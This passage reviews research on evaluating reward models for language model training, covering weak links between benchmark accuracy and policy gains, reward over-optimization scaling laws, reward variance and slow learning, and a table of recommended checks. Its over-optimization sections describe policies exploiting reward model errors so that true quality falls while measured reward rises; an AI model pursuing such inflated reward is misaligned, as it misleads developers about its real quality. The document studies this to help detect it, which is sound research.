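Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, had each label responses to 8,000 prompts, and used each model's labels to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimization. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on these copies and a few unmodified models. The nine copies were rated from 1172 to 1216, so the best should beat the worst only 56% of the time. The original Llama model was rated 1178, higher than four of the nine copies.

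Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. With nine models, 0.77 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many candidate measures tends to exaggerate the correlation. All nine models had high RewardBench scores, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that a low score would be better.

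People also don't always prefer the correct answer. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the wrong program higher than the correct one 56% of the time in one set of coding tasks, but the policy trained on it ranked third of the nine policies among Arena's visitors.

Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how much it improves a language model in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. Another reward model supplied the rewards treated as true, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the results.

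*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports better results for itself than for two older data sets. A version of tau that gives more weight to the top ranks was 0.34 for best-of-n and 0.48 for PPO, compared with −0.15 to 0.09 for the older data sets. However, its Spearman correlations are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be with only six reward models. The Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.37, and a random ordering of six models would score at least that high about a quarter of the time.

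*R-Align* (2026) compares just two generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing only a score. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. But a policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

### Over-optimization

A reward model can have an excellent rank correlation and still be a bad target for optimization. Suppose there are 100 possible responses to a prompt, and a reward model orders 99 of them perfectly but gives the worst one the highest score. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 98% and its tau is 0.96. If we sample ten responses at random and pick the one with the highest score, we get the worst response about 10% of the time. With 100 samples, we get it 63% of the time, and a policy trained for long enough against this reward model will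 produce it almost every time, even though random test pairs rarely include it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized policies against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

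Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score R, counted from its starting value, closely followed

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out an example. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would change like this:

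| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000 responses. That is fairly strong evidence for the formula, at least in their setup.

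Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data size. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing this distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

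Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of learned reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward keeps rising. For it to fall, the noise must have a non-normal distribution, or the reward model must systematically score some kinds of response too high.

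Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

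A reward model's accuracy doesn't predict when the true reward will begin to fall. Wen and colleagues found that the true reward hardly fell at all for some reward models but fell clearly for others of similar accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with one judge that had been trained for the task reached a peak rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the untuned version of the judge was rated 542 at that step, so which judge is better depends on when training stops.

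### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model that makes no mistakes can still give the policy little to learn from. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. If nearly all the policy's responses get the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate training time to reward variance, the average squared distance between the rewards of a policy's responses and their mean. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

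Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues first put the reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance if it uses most of its range on responses that the policy rarely writes. For example, it might give 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to the three responses that the policy usually writes and 10 to a fourth that the policy almost never writes. Even if this ranking were correct, the policy would learn very slowly.

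To test the theory, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other language models. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward so that it ranked responses in the same order but gave them very similar scores. The table shows four of the six, along with the true reward.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
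|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. This advantage didn't last, because policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

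Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data. For accuracy on other models' responses, the correlation was −0.51, partly because one of the six was designed to be perfectly accurate but to improve true reward slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. A second experiment showed that high variance isn't enough by itself. Training with the highest-variance public reward model produced the largest increase in the reward being optimized, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

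A benchmark made from other models' responses would have ranked the table's third reward model above the first two, although it was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Their reward models differed only in label noise, so a model that was accurate on one source of responses was probably accurate on the others.

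Shang and colleagues found another way that a correct reward can slow learning. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, it first learns to write the mediocre one almost every time and gets stuck there. Wrongly giving the mediocre response −1 helps, because the policy then learns to write the best one directly.

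They used this idea to adjust accuracy, so that a wrong ordering doesn't count as a mistake if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. Training would make that response less likely anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation was still below the 0.4 mentioned earlier.

### The case for ranking tests

Accuracy and tau are still useful because they are quick to compute. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while Frick and colleagues had to train nine policies and collect votes for six days. Developers couldn't do that for every version of a reward model.

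Ranking tests within prompts are also unaffected by the arbitrary offset and scale of the scores. Reward variance depends on scale, so its value depends on how researchers standardize the rewards. Sood similarly argues for comparing language models by win rate rather than average score, because a judge may be fairly good at picking the better response even when the sizes of its scores mean little.

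Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards. This may explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n results so much better than PPO results. Malik and colleagues describe good benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for training. That seems about right as a rule of thumb, but it can't be strictly true, because Shang and colleagues give an example of an error that helps.

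### Which checks to run

The evidence supports using several checks, because a reward model can pass any one of them and still fail in training.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with how often labelers agree | A reward model that hasn't learned the preferences | Biases that the labelers share |
| Accuracy or tau within prompts, on the policy's own responses | Poor judgment of the text it will have to score | Responses that the policy learns to write later |
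| Best-of-n with increasing n, marked by a trusted judge | High scores for bad responses | Bad responses too rare to turn up in the samples |
| Reward variance on the policy's responses, after standardizing the scale | Slow learning | Whether the reward favors the right responses |
| Calibration error and log loss | Misleading probabilities | Most differences in policy quality |
| A short training run with independent evaluation | A reward model that doesn't suit the policy | Over-optimization that starts after the run ends |

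In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error predicted policy quality poorly. Its rank correlation was 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results.

The best-of-n check can reveal over-optimization without any training. Frick and colleagues ran it with up to 32 answers per question and automatic marking. On one set of programming tasks, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of choices grew. A developer could use the checks that take less compute to choose a few reward models, then do short training runs with them. Those runs should use the policy the developer plans to train, since Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another. Saving and testing the policy at several points also helps, because a single test at the end can't distinguish a policy that never improved from one that improved and then got worse.
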